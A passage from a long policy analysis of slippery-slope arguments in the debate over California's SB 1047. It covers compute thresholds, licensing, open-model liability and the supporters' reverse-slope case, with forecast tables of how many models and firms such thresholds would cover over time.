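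Both descriptions were partly right. Under the draft text, which a reader quoted in a comment on Hyperdimensional, the Division could set the number of operations for a model trained from scratch but could not change the $100 million minimum. The draft had no dollar minimum for a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, so coverage would depend only on the Division's compute figure. Ball saw nothing to stop the Division from setting a different figure for each industry. The version that passed closed this gap with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

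This link depends on cost-lowering, in which an early rule makes later ones politically easier to adopt. A campaigner needs both chambers and the governor to amend a statute, but only the agency to change a regulation. Small changes could also help, since few voters would notice a revised number of floating-point operations. The early drafts also covered models with performance "similar" to those above the threshold, which made the boundary vague. The Foundation for American Innovation objected that regulators would decide what "similar" meant. It had little objection to the threshold itself and wrote that a bill limited to testing and reporting for the largest models would be "perfectly sensible".

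**Cheaper compute.** Brian Chau, in his newsletter From the New World, called SB 1047's compute threshold "a moving target". The same money buys more computation each year, so a firm with an unchanged budget will eventually cross a fixed threshold. Based on mid-2024 trends, he expected the bill to apply to at least one model within a year and to a wide range of models in roughly four years. a16z cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer training at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, would reach it in about 20 months.

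Strictly, this link is a direct effect rather than a slippery slope, because Volokh's definition of a slope requires another decision and a fixed threshold can cover more firms without one. It becomes a slope if the people who could raise the threshold have reasons not to, as an agency that wants a larger jurisdiction might.

The $100 million floor, added after the earliest drafts, also changes the effect of falling prices. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $120 million today and $60 million in two years. With a compute test alone, cheaper chips would let more firms train covered models. Because the bill also set a spending threshold, a firm that repeated the run two years later would be exempt. a16z replied that the floor was "largely meaningless" because investors had given many AI start-ups well over $100 million. But the bill counted the cost of the computing power used to train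 one model, which can be far less than a start-up's total funding.

The letter also contains a weak calculation. In it, a16z counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, up from none sixteen months earlier. But the bill applied that figure to the compute used to fine-tune a model it already covered, while a16z counted the compute of whole training runs. The increase shows how fast training compute was growing, but not that the bill would have covered those three models.

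The letter's historical example is better. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to certain countries, and defined "fast" by operations per second. According to a16z, those limits would cover today's smartphones. The example shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but it fits poorly with the firm's complaint that officials could change the threshold, since someone has to update it. A rule that let officials raise the threshold but never lower it would have met both objections.

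**From filing to asking permission.** An early draft of SB 1047 let developers claim a "limited duty exemption" if they certified before training, under penalty of perjury, that the model would be safe. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that developers often can't know a model's capabilities that early, and that the Division risked becoming a "bureaucratic bottleneck". Chau thought developers would have to choose between risking a felony and spending months or years on compliance. By August the exemption was gone, but developers still had to sign a statement of the critical harms their model might cause. a16z expected lawyers to advise start-ups to list every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less useful.

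A developer who files such a statement may go ahead without waiting for an answer, so none of this is licensing. Opponents argued that fear would have much the same result, and Ng predicted that some teams would not release their most advanced products. That would also be a direct effect of the rules, whereas the slippery-slope claim is that the state will later gain the power to refuse permission.

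Ball came nearest to explaining how a reporting duty would turn into a licence. In his account, legislators reward the Division with wider powers after it has helped them against AI companies. Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism would also apply, because the state would already have the files, the definitions and a staff who know the companies. In 2023 Howard described the result, in which anyone wanting to match the best existing models would need permission from an undemocratic board. He thought this board might become the most powerful group in the world. However, he was criticising a proposal to license models outright, so he did not need to explain how a reporting duty would lead to licensing. The argument's force comes from the step from reporting to permission, but the opponents wrote less about that step than about any other.

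### From a licence to surveillance

Several opponents thought that licensing would lead to something worse. Howard doubted that governments could enforce limits on training compute, because the graphics chips that train models also run computer games. Volunteers around the world could link their machines over the internet and train a model together, as they have pooled home computers for scientific projects. To prevent this, a government would need to build monitoring into the chips. Howard quoted Yo Shavit, who had studied how such monitoring might work and thought that policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replied that control could not work without such policing.

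Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the same point. In a TIME article, partly reproduced in the institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he said that stopping unlicensed training would take "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules. In 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, published by the institute, he urged Congress to keep AI developers out of a "regulatory cage". Andreessen imagined a world government monitoring every computer and seizing rogue chips.

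This is an enforcement-need slope. A compute limit that people evade makes further controls look necessary, as the ignored marijuana ban did in Volokh's example. The argument assumes that governments will respond to evasion by tightening the limit, but they could also drop it, and Howard's view that controls on AI are "pointless and ineffective" would be a reason to do so. He and Andreessen had some evidence of what the most alarmed would support, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had proposed airstrikes on unauthorised data centres. But Yudkowsky was far removed from the officials and legislators who would have to approve such a policy.

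### From liability to closed models

The liability argument starts from the fact that a developer cannot control copies of an open-weight model. Other people can retrain them, remove their safeguards or combine them with other software. If the law makes the developer liable for the results, the developer takes on a risk it cannot measure or reduce, and its lawyers will tell it to keep the weights private.

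Howard made this argument to the bill's authors in April 2024, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will ever misuse it. If the law held them liable for misuse, he wrote, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools. The Foundation for American Innovation cited MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, so the attack might have passed the bill's $500 million threshold. MafiaBoy used a personal computer, but the foundation argued that prosecuting Microsoft would have been absurd. By the same reasoning, it argued, if a hacker fine-tunes an open model such as Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is at fault.

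Chau also objected to the bill's definition of a derivative model, which included any combination of the original with other software. He argued that if a criminal used a model to write an ordinary introductory e-mail and attached malware to it, the model's developer could be liable even though the model had done nothing unusual.

The analogy with word processors is strongest for harms a criminal could have caused anyway. It is weaker if a model gives people a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack, which is the case that worried supporters of SB 1047. A later draft of the bill partly accounted for this difference by excluding harm done with information the public could already get elsewhere, as the reader of Ball's newsletter noted.

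The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down raised the same problem more sharply. The draft that the Foundation for American Innovation criticised applied it to all copies and derivatives, so only a developer that kept its model closed could comply. Later amendments exempted derivatives the developer didn't control. Assembly staff said developers would need to shut down only models they controlled. In August, a16z argued that the requirement still applied to every copy of a covered model, because the words about control referred only to derivatives. In the version that passed, the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

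So far the argument is about direct effects. If the wording makes open release too risky, developers will stop as soon as the law applies, without any further action by a legislature or court. Ng's letter does make a slippery-slope claim. A developer might release a model today with safeguards it honestly thinks are reasonable, and years later, after opinion about AI has shifted, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were not. The standard would have become stricter without any change to the statute's wording. This slope depends on vague wording and precedent, and partly on changed attitudes. A developer who expects it may keep a model closed even though the current law would allow its release.

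a16z pointed to another route. The bill set up an advisory committee to issue guidelines on open-source models and to advise the legislature on future laws. Guidelines of this kind don't bind anyone, but courts often use them as evidence of what is reasonable. The bill's duties already applied to every covered model, so the firm concluded that the committee could only add to the burdens on open ones. That holds as long as the bill stays as written. A committee that advises legislators could also recommend an exemption, and a16z's own letter mentions tax credits for open-source models as something a separate bill might provide.

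Howard made a similar forecast about Europe in July 2023, when the AI Act was still being negotiated. He warned that the Act "may effectively ban open source foundation models", and quoted the policy analyst Alex Engler, who thought the Council's draft would endanger open-source contributors. Both were commenting on drafts, and the Act as adopted exempts most free and open models from some of its duties.

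### Why large companies might want the slope

Rules that reduce competition may be worth more to large companies than they cost. Andreessen explained this with economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists wanted on moral grounds and bootleggers wanted because they sold illegal drink. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. He didn't ask how large they would have become without the Act, so the example doesn't show that the law helped them.

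a16z wrote that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" to deal with certificates and audits, while start-ups must pay outside counsel. Ng worried that companies hostile to open-source models would lobby the Division to raise the cost of compliance, and that volunteers with no revenue could not afford lobbyists. Volokh calls this kind of slippery slope a political-power slope. A mild rule slightly favours large firms, which grow relative to their rivals and use their greater influence to get a rule that favours them more. His example of marijuana advertising is similar, except that the AI companies would be lobbying for stricter rules.

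If this argument is right, large companies ought to welcome the first step. One reader of Ball's newsletter joked that OpenAI's lobbyists had done "a terrific job" drafting SB 1047, but OpenAI later opposed the bill, as did Google and Meta. Their opposition doesn't refute the argument, because a company can oppose a bill for its costs and still gain an advantage over smaller rivals once it passes. But the argument's supporters need evidence of that advantage, and can't rely on what they suppose the companies wanted. These supporters had interests too. In its letter, a16z described itself as a leading investor in open-source developers, with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies.

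Howard considered what licensing would do in two possible futures. If AI turns out to be useful but limited, he thought licensing would be unnecessary and would probably let some companies capture their regulator, but that society could live with this. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argued, licensing would give a few companies and officials full use of it and leave everyone else with a restricted service. Those shut out would have a strong incentive to steal the weights or bribe someone to get them, and the licensed companies could use their models to build better ones faster than anyone else.

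This is a stronger argument than the complaint about legal fees, because it accepts the assumption behind safety rules, that AI may become dangerous. The more dangerous AI becomes, the more Howard fears restricting who has it. But greater danger also makes a rule that prevents disasters more valuable. The choice depends on whether a powerful model is more dangerous when few people have it or when many do. Howard thought it was safer with many, because he believed that most people would use AI to create and protect, and that outside experts find flaws that a company's own staff miss.

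He also thought that the path would be "very hard to turn back" from, since companies that profit from a bad rule will defend it. He cited leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades although its inventor knew that lead was poisonous. Ball, who had worked on the American AI Action Plan at the White House, made a similar point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His big concern was that society would lock itself in to "some suboptimal dynamic" and bring about the future it was trying to avoid. Even a modest chance of a feared outcome matters more if the outcome is hard to reverse.

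### Objections that don't depend on a slope

Much of what opponents wrote about SB 1047 concerned its direct effects. The a16z letter contains at least five such objections: the bill would interfere unlawfully with interstate commerce, push developers out of California, duplicate existing criminal laws, expose trade secrets to public records requests and weaken the United States against China. Thierer's worries about lost innovation also concern direct effects, as does most of Ng's complaint that nobody could tell how to comply.

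Howard also argued that a defect would make the bill too weak. In *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047 was actually meant for systems, not models* (June 2024), he wrote that the bill borrowed a definition written for complete AI systems and, as a result, "fails to cover anything". If so, the remedy was better drafting. These objections may be good reasons to vote against a bill, but they don't depend on whether further laws would follow.

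### What the opponents would accept

Few of these writers opposed every rule. Howard wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses of AI and to make people disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Ng would have welcomed a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill's protections for whistleblowers and preferred that Congress act rather than a single state. Ball favoured technical standards and stricter checks on the equipment needed to make biological weapons. With the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, he also proposed that Congress forbid the states to regulate AI models, which would prevent California from moving on to stricter rules for models, whatever its legislators wanted.

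Rules on how AI is used are open to the same political pressure. If teachers' unions are strong enough to turn a safety office against AI tutoring, they may be strong enough to get a law against it without the office. Ball's argument therefore depends on the office making some difference, perhaps by giving the unions a less visible way to act, or one that affects every use of a model at once.

By 2025 Ball had moved some way towards rules for frontier developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which he co-wrote before joining the White House, proposed that such laws cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A law of this kind wouldn't need a compute threshold for each model, so an agency could not widen the law's reach by lowering one. It would still need a test of which developers count as large, and someone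 would have to keep that test up to date.

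## The supporters' case: limited rules stay limited, and refusing them is riskier

Supporters of SB 1047 answered the slippery-slope argument in three ways. Senator Wiener and others said that limits in the bill would keep it narrow. Several writers predicted that defeating it would lead to a harsher law. And some people, including a prominent AI executive by 2026, thought that the outcome opponents feared would be a good one. These answers are in some tension, since people who hope for licensing are less credible when they say a bill won't lead to it.

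### The limits in the bill

On 1 July 2024 Wiener wrote to a16z and to Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had also attacked the bill. His *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) told them that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to train or release a model. In August he repeated the point to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He called licensing "overly invasive" and noted that Altman had recommended it.

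His case rested on four limits. The bill covered only very large training runs, those runs had to cost more than $100 million, no official could approve or refuse a model, and anything further would need another act of the legislature. The text of the bill, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), makes some of these limits firmer than others.

The cost floor was the firmest limit. In the final version, California's Government Operations Agency could revise the compute threshold but not the dollar figure, which, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech explained, would move only with inflation. Even if officials had cut the compute threshold to almost nothing, a model that cost $40 million to train would still have been exempt. To gain power over cheap models built for schools or law firms, the agency would have had to go back to the legislature.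 But it would already have had some power over any giant general-purpose model those schools used, so the floor does not address that part of Ball's argument.

The compute threshold was a weaker limit, because the agency had to issue new figures by 1 January 2027 and each year after. If it missed the date, 10^26 stayed in force. a16z attacked this power to revise the figure, which was among the amendments that California Assembly committee staff described in June 2024. In July Wiener cited the power in reply to Y Combinator's complaint that a fixed number would go out of date.

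The agency had to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, consider the thresholds in federal rules, and hear from industry, academics and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, chosen by the governor and legislative leaders, then had to approve the result. But the bill set no minimum number of operations, so much depended on whether these officials wanted to raise or lower the threshold.

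Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, hoped the threshold would be raised. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, about an earlier draft of the bill, he recalled that California's minimum wage was once 15 cents an hour and that the state raised it when inflation made the figure unreasonable. He called this the optimistic case, but the comparison is fair, because companies caught by an outdated threshold would have as much reason to ask for a change as workers had to ask for a higher wage.

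Wiener was right that the bill gave nobody the power to approve models, and developers had until 30 days after a model's first release to submit a statement of compliance. However, the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The state could therefore stop a release, but it would have had to act first and persuade a judge, whereas under licensing the developer has to persuade an official. Wiener told the investors in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The text that passed was broader. It allowed penalties for a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety, and an injunction required no harm.

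The claim that every extension would need a new law is only partly true. Covering cheaper models or requiring approvals would have needed one. But each year the agency would also have issued binding rules for audits, along with guidance that could contain "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' safety duties. Developers would have had to consider this guidance, though the bill did not say that they must follow it. The bill's definition of critical harm also included other grave harms of "comparable severity", and the bill called for the act to be construed liberally. Officials and judges could therefore have made the duties heavier for the same few companies without a new law.

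Part of Ball's story about schools is still possible under this reading. The attorney general could have demanded a company's unredacted safety plan and audit report at any time, perhaps to please the teachers' unions. But to get a court order, the state would have had to show that the company had violated its duties, which concern weapons, mass casualties and comparable disasters, not teaching children at home.

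Two supporters of SB 1047 admitted that its narrow text might not stay narrow. Alexander had recently reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, who argued that courts had stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond what anyone wanted when it passed. Alexander wrote that the bill could likewise be "excellent or terrible" depending on who interpreted it, and the best he could say was that it was better drafted than most. Kevin Werbach, in his newsletter Accountable AI, could imagine over-aggressive courts or regulators reading it too strictly, but thought people should weigh this against the danger of having no safety law. Both accepted a small risk of a slippery slope in exchange for a useful rule, which is a stronger position than denying the risk.

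After the veto, Alexander also looked at share prices, in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. When the market opened, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, roughly the same as the Nasdaq index. The day before, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have restored about a third of any value that investors expected the bill to destroy. Share prices also reflect expected later laws, so this tests the slippery-slope claim too, though the test is not a sensitive one. If investors had expected SB 1047 and everything after it to cost these companies 3 per cent of their value, the veto would have added only 1 per cent, and shares often move that much in a day. The share prices of four large companies are also a poor guide to how the bill would have affected small open-source developers.

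### What the limits leave out

An opponent can accept all these limits and still object, because a limit in a statute binds the agency but not the next legislature. Ball's forecast was about what legislators would do once the office existed. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) explained why new rules would then be easier to pass. A fire-safety rule for restaurants is much easier to pass when the law already defines a restaurant and officials already keep track of them than when the bill must first explain what a restaurant is. The commenter thought SB 1047 would have supplied this kind of framework for AI, and that the large companies opposed it partly for that reason.

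This is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, described by someone who wanted more regulation. But the reader had first used the argument about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which already set a threshold of 10^26 operations for federal reporting. Lawmakers could borrow that definition whether or not California passed anything. SB 1047 would have added auditors, a board and a set of files, and those additions might have made a later licence cheaper to introduce.

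### The harsher law after an accident

Wiener's July letter also made a slippery-slope argument in the other direction, warning that a critical harm could cause public trust to collapse and the industry to lose its "license to experiment". After the veto, Mowshowitz wrote that a catastrophe could lead to "draconian restrictions", and that SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill the industry would ever get. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. The company argued that delay might produce "knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm.

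Supporters predict that a government with no safety rule will respond more harshly and less sensibly to a serious accident than a government that has one, mainly because it will know less. Without published tests, incident reports or officials who know the companies, legislators can't tell which practice caused the harm, so they restrict everything that resembles it. Anthropic wanted companies to publish risk evaluations of each new generation of models, partly to build a public record that lawmakers could use.

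Mowshowitz and Alexander also argued that defeating SB 1047 could lead to stricter rules even without an accident. Governor Newsom had said he wanted to regulate AI, but had objected to singling out the largest models. Mowshowitz expected him to regulate particular uses of AI instead, with a growing list of things that anyone deploying a model must prevent. Those rules would fall on the small firms and academics whom SB 1047 had exempted. Alexander expected safety advocates to look for new allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked whether they should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind one omnibus bill. Alexander pointed out that safety advocates had already weakened SB 1047 and that large technology companies had fought it anyway, and he quoted a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise". Volokh would call this a political-power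 slope, because the defeat of a moderate bill pushes its organisers into a larger coalition that wants stricter rules.

Both versions are slippery-slope arguments, since refusing a bill has no legal effect of its own. Here supporters expect trouble from the absence of regulatory machinery, so the evidence would be a government improvising with powers meant for something else. One possible case came in 2026, when federal officials used export controls against an Anthropic model. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who both work on AI policy at free-market organisations, complained of "arbitrary, unexplained" action, according to *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, a news item on the R Street Institute's website. California already had a transparency law by then, so the case supports the prediction only if the missing rule was a federal one.

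The hardest question for the reverse slope is whether the harsh law would have come anyway. A terrible accident would frighten legislators even if a mild rule were in force, and they might take the accident as proof that mild rules fail. Call the chance of a serious accident a, the chance of licensing after one h, and the chance of licensing without one c. The overall chance is then

P(licensing) = a × h + (1 − a) × c.

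Ball argues that a mild rule raises c. Supporters answer that it lowers a by preventing accidents, and lowers h by giving frightened legislators a better option than panicking. Invented figures can support either side.

| Invented case | Chance of accident (a) | Licensing after an accident (h) | Licensing without one (c) | Overall chance of licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
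| Rule prevents some accidents and calms the response | 15% | 40% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Rule prevents none and calms the response a little | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

In the second row, the mild rule lowers the chance of licensing even though it doubles the risk Ball described. In the third row, it raises the overall chance of licensing. a16z argued that SB 1047 would not achieve its goals. If that was right, the third row is closer to the truth. Opponents who think safety rules are useless therefore have a reason to reject the reverse slope too, while those who think the rules work but cost too much have to take it more seriously.

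The obstacles that stopped SB 1047 could also stop a harsher bill. Mowshowitz undercut his own warning when he dismissed Newsom's complaint that the bill was not comprehensive enough, saying that a more comprehensive one would have been more likely to be vetoed. Werbach, writing before the decision, thought that if SB 1047 failed it was "hard to see another measure gaining sufficient support". He feared that nothing would follow, which is the opposite of a reverse slope. However, in a poll whose wording Ball had helped to write, Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62 per cent to 25, so there was demand for rules whatever the governor did, though Mowshowitz accepted that most voters had hardly thought about the subject.

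California's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, was milder. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by California Assembly staff. This counts against Alexander's expectation of a harsher bill next time, at least for rules on the models themselves. It is weak evidence about the prediction of what would follow an accident, because no AI disaster on the scale SB 1047 addressed had yet happened.

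### The opponents' reply to the reverse slope

Ball replied the day after the veto in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, where he shared the fear of use-based rules and compared them to filing paperwork with the government each time you want to do something new with a computer. But he thought some supporters were "threatening a kind of revenge arc", in which they would join people who simply dislike technology. This is a good reply to the coalition version. If a stricter bill comes because safety advocates decide to back it, they can prevent it by declining, so their forecast is partly an announcement of their own plans. The reply doesn't work against the accident version, since nobody in the debate would choose an accident.

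Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces and seeking agreement on audits, whistleblower protections or transparency separately. Alexander doubted that a slightly weaker bill would win over any opponents, and thought it was up to Ball to show that such opponents existed. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, made a similar complaint during the debate over New York's RAISE Act, another bill for frontier developers. Its author admired Ball and the law professor Kevin Frazier, who agreed that catastrophic risks call for targeted rules, but noted that they opposed the actual bills. Someone can consistently reject several badly written bills. Still, people who want a limited rule in place to prevent a panicked response to an accident have to accept some bill before one happens, and it will have faults.

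### Those who want the feared outcome

Alexander didn't dispute that SB 1047 might one day prevent companies from releasing open models. He reasoned that once models could help build nuclear weapons, a developer would have to show that its safeguards would last, and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with open weights. He responded to this prospect with "Sounds . . . good?", though he admitted he did not know whether it would permanently end cutting-edge open models. Wiener, by contrast, had told a16z it was false that the bill would effectively ban open release. Both can be right, because the effect would depend on how dangerous models became. The change Alexander described would follow from the bill's own terms, without another vote, so it is a delayed direct effect rather than a slippery slope.

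By 2026 people who had supported milder rules wanted the government to have the power to block releases. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable danger, the government would be able to block the model's release or reverse it. He compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He also thought AI might soon need stricter controls, like those for nuclear materials.

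Opponents had strong evidence of where supporters wanted to go. Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and Amodei now described such measures as ways to "preserve optionality, tee up a fast reaction in the future". He also wrote that information gained through transparency could help legislators design later laws. That is the mechanism a cost-lowering slope needs, and a voter using Volokh's ad hominem heuristic would have been right to suspect that Amodei would not stop at transparency rules.

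The transparency laws may not have caused the change. The reason Amodei gave was that the danger had become plain, especially after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. If that was his reason, he might have asked for the same powers even if no state had passed a transparency law. Other supporters of SB 1047 did not share his aims. Wiener had rejected licensing, and Werbach opposed banning open models because he thought a ban would not keep them from criminals.

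An opinion article published by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, in autumn 2026 contains a more fundamental case for licensing. Shareholders can lose no more than they invest, and the law justifies this privilege by ensuring that the harm a company does to others can be paid for. When a chemical plant explodes, victims can turn to insurance, bonds and compensation funds. No fund can pay for a catastrophe that kills most of the people entitled to claim, so the writer concluded that rules for such risks must take effect before the harm occurs. He wanted Congress to bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public until they held a federal licence, which would require independent evaluation and allow officials to halt training. He also wanted an agreement with China modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argued that inspectors could verify it because only a few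 factories make the most advanced chips and frontier training needs huge data centres.

For anyone convinced by this, a higher chance of licensing is a reason to support a mild rule, as a higher chance of confiscation was for Krauthammer. Even if the opponents' forecast is accurate, it gives that person no reason to vote against the first step. Arguments like these therefore make the feared outcome more likely and give others reasons to think it less bad, and each person has to decide how much weight to put on each effect.

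Opponents have to answer this by arguing that licensing itself is bad, and the slippery slope adds nothing to that argument. Howard's fear that licences would concentrate power is one answer. Another appears in Amodei's own essay, which observed that a new drug usually takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, partly because they start from pessimistic assumptions. Amodei urged regulators to prepare faster routes, but an opponent can ask why a regulator for AI models would avoid the same habits. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so he accepted that officials might misuse the power to block. The Common Dreams article cited medicines, aviation and nuclear power as industries that licensing had made safer without destroying them. Those examples show that an industry can survive licensing, but not how many useful products licensing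 kept off the market.

### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about how much to value innovation or safety may never settle that difference. They also disagree about several matters that evidence could resolve:

1. **Thresholds.** When officials can revise a compute threshold, do they raise it as computing gets cheaper, or do they let it reach smaller developers?
2. **Approval powers.** Are governments that adopt reporting rules more likely to introduce licensing later than similar governments that don't?
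3. **Prevention.** Do reporting, testing and audit duties prevent accidents that companies would not have prevented by themselves?
4. **Panic.** After a serious accident, do governments with no safety rules impose harsher restrictions than those that already have mild ones?
5. **Open models.** Do developers keep weights private because they fear lawsuits, or for commercial reasons that would apply without any new law?
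6. **The use of licences.** Can officials use a power to block releases to stop dangerous models without also using it to favour some companies, and would a licence stop developers in other countries?

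## Do compute thresholds reach more developers over time?

SB 1047's opponents expected its compute threshold to reach smaller and smaller firms. That could happen if training runs outgrow a fixed threshold, officials lower the threshold, or lawmakers replace compute with another test. Lowering the threshold or changing the test could be a step on a slippery slope. Growth past a fixed threshold is a direct effect of the original rule and the easiest of the three to measure.

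### When training runs outgrow the number

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no known model exceeded 10^26, the usual American threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, had identified 33 models at or above 10^25. It put two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26.

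Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals to 2028. They assumed that computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30 to 40 per cent of it on training models for release. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The ranges below contain 90 per cent of their simulations.

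| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, the true counts fell within its ranges. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. But a separate forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

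The growth may be slower. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a small number of organisations increasingly dominated the frontier. It also found that companies disclose less about their most capable models, so outsiders will find it harder to tell how many have crossed a threshold.

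These are also counts of models, but the opponents' fear was about developers. Only twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. When OpenAI trains another large model, the rule doesn't cover any new company. At that ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers, but that is probably too high because the established companies keep adding models.

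Most of the developers closest to the threshold were not small either. If the EU had doubled its threshold to 2 × 10^25 in mid-2025, four of the twelve would have dropped out: Nvidia, Huawei, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Inflection, the only start-up of the four. The twelve also include other young companies, such as France's Mistral, so the threshold had reached beyond the largest companies. But on the evidence to mid-2025, it had reached wealthy companies that had recently taken up AI at least as much as small ones.

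### When a small firm would cross

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how soon a particular small firm would be covered. *Data on AI Models* reports that the compute used to train notable models grows about 4.4-fold a year, and spending on the largest models grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much training each year, though this is approximate because the two rates describe different sets of models.

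In 2025 a run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars. Suppose it cost $20 million, so that a run of 10^26 cost $200 million, and take a firm that spends $10 million on its largest run. Its money buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's figure and a twentieth of California's. The time it takes to cross a compute threshold is

years = ln(threshold ÷ the firm's present compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in its compute).

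The firm's compute grows 1.8-fold a year if its budget stays the same, and 4.4-fold a year if its budget grows as fast as spending at the frontier.

| Rule covers a model that | Firm that keeps spending $10 million | Firm whose spending grows 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| used more than 10^25 FLOP | about 1 year | about 6 months |
| used more than 10^26 FLOP | about 5 years | about 2 years |
| cost more than $100 million | never | about 2 years 8 months |
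| used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million | never | about 2 years 8 months |

The table supports Chau's complaint about a compute threshold with no dollar floor. Even if a dollar bought only 1.4 times as much training each year, the firm with a constant budget would still cross both thresholds, but later, reaching 10^25 after about two years and 10^26 after about nine.

Where a law requires a developer to meet both a compute test and a cost test, the compute figure soon stops limiting who is covered. On these assumptions, the price of a 10^26 FLOP run falls to $100 million in about 14 months. After that, anyone who spends $100 million at normal prices gets more than 10^26 FLOP and so meets both tests. An agency could not then have covered anyone new by cutting SB 1047's compute figure, though it could still have exempted some developers by raising it.

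For fine-tuning, the bill left officials more room to expand its coverage. It covered developers who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a covered model and spent more than $10 million doing so. At the assumed prices, that much computing costs $60 million, and the cost takes about three years to fall to $10 million. During those years the agency could have lowered the computing threshold to cover firms that spent, say, $20 million on a modification. The investors' complaint about officials' power over the definition was strongest here, although the bill required a board to approve any change.

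A rule could instead cover models trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest model so far. This threshold would adjust automatically as larger models are trained. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, it would have covered five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) instead of twelve.

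People who fear that a threshold will eventually cover small firms have reason to prefer one set relative to the largest training run. But under such a rule, a model dangerous enough to cover in 2025 would be exempt a few years later, though no safer, because another developer had trained a much larger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which their competitors may keep secret.

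### Who can change the number

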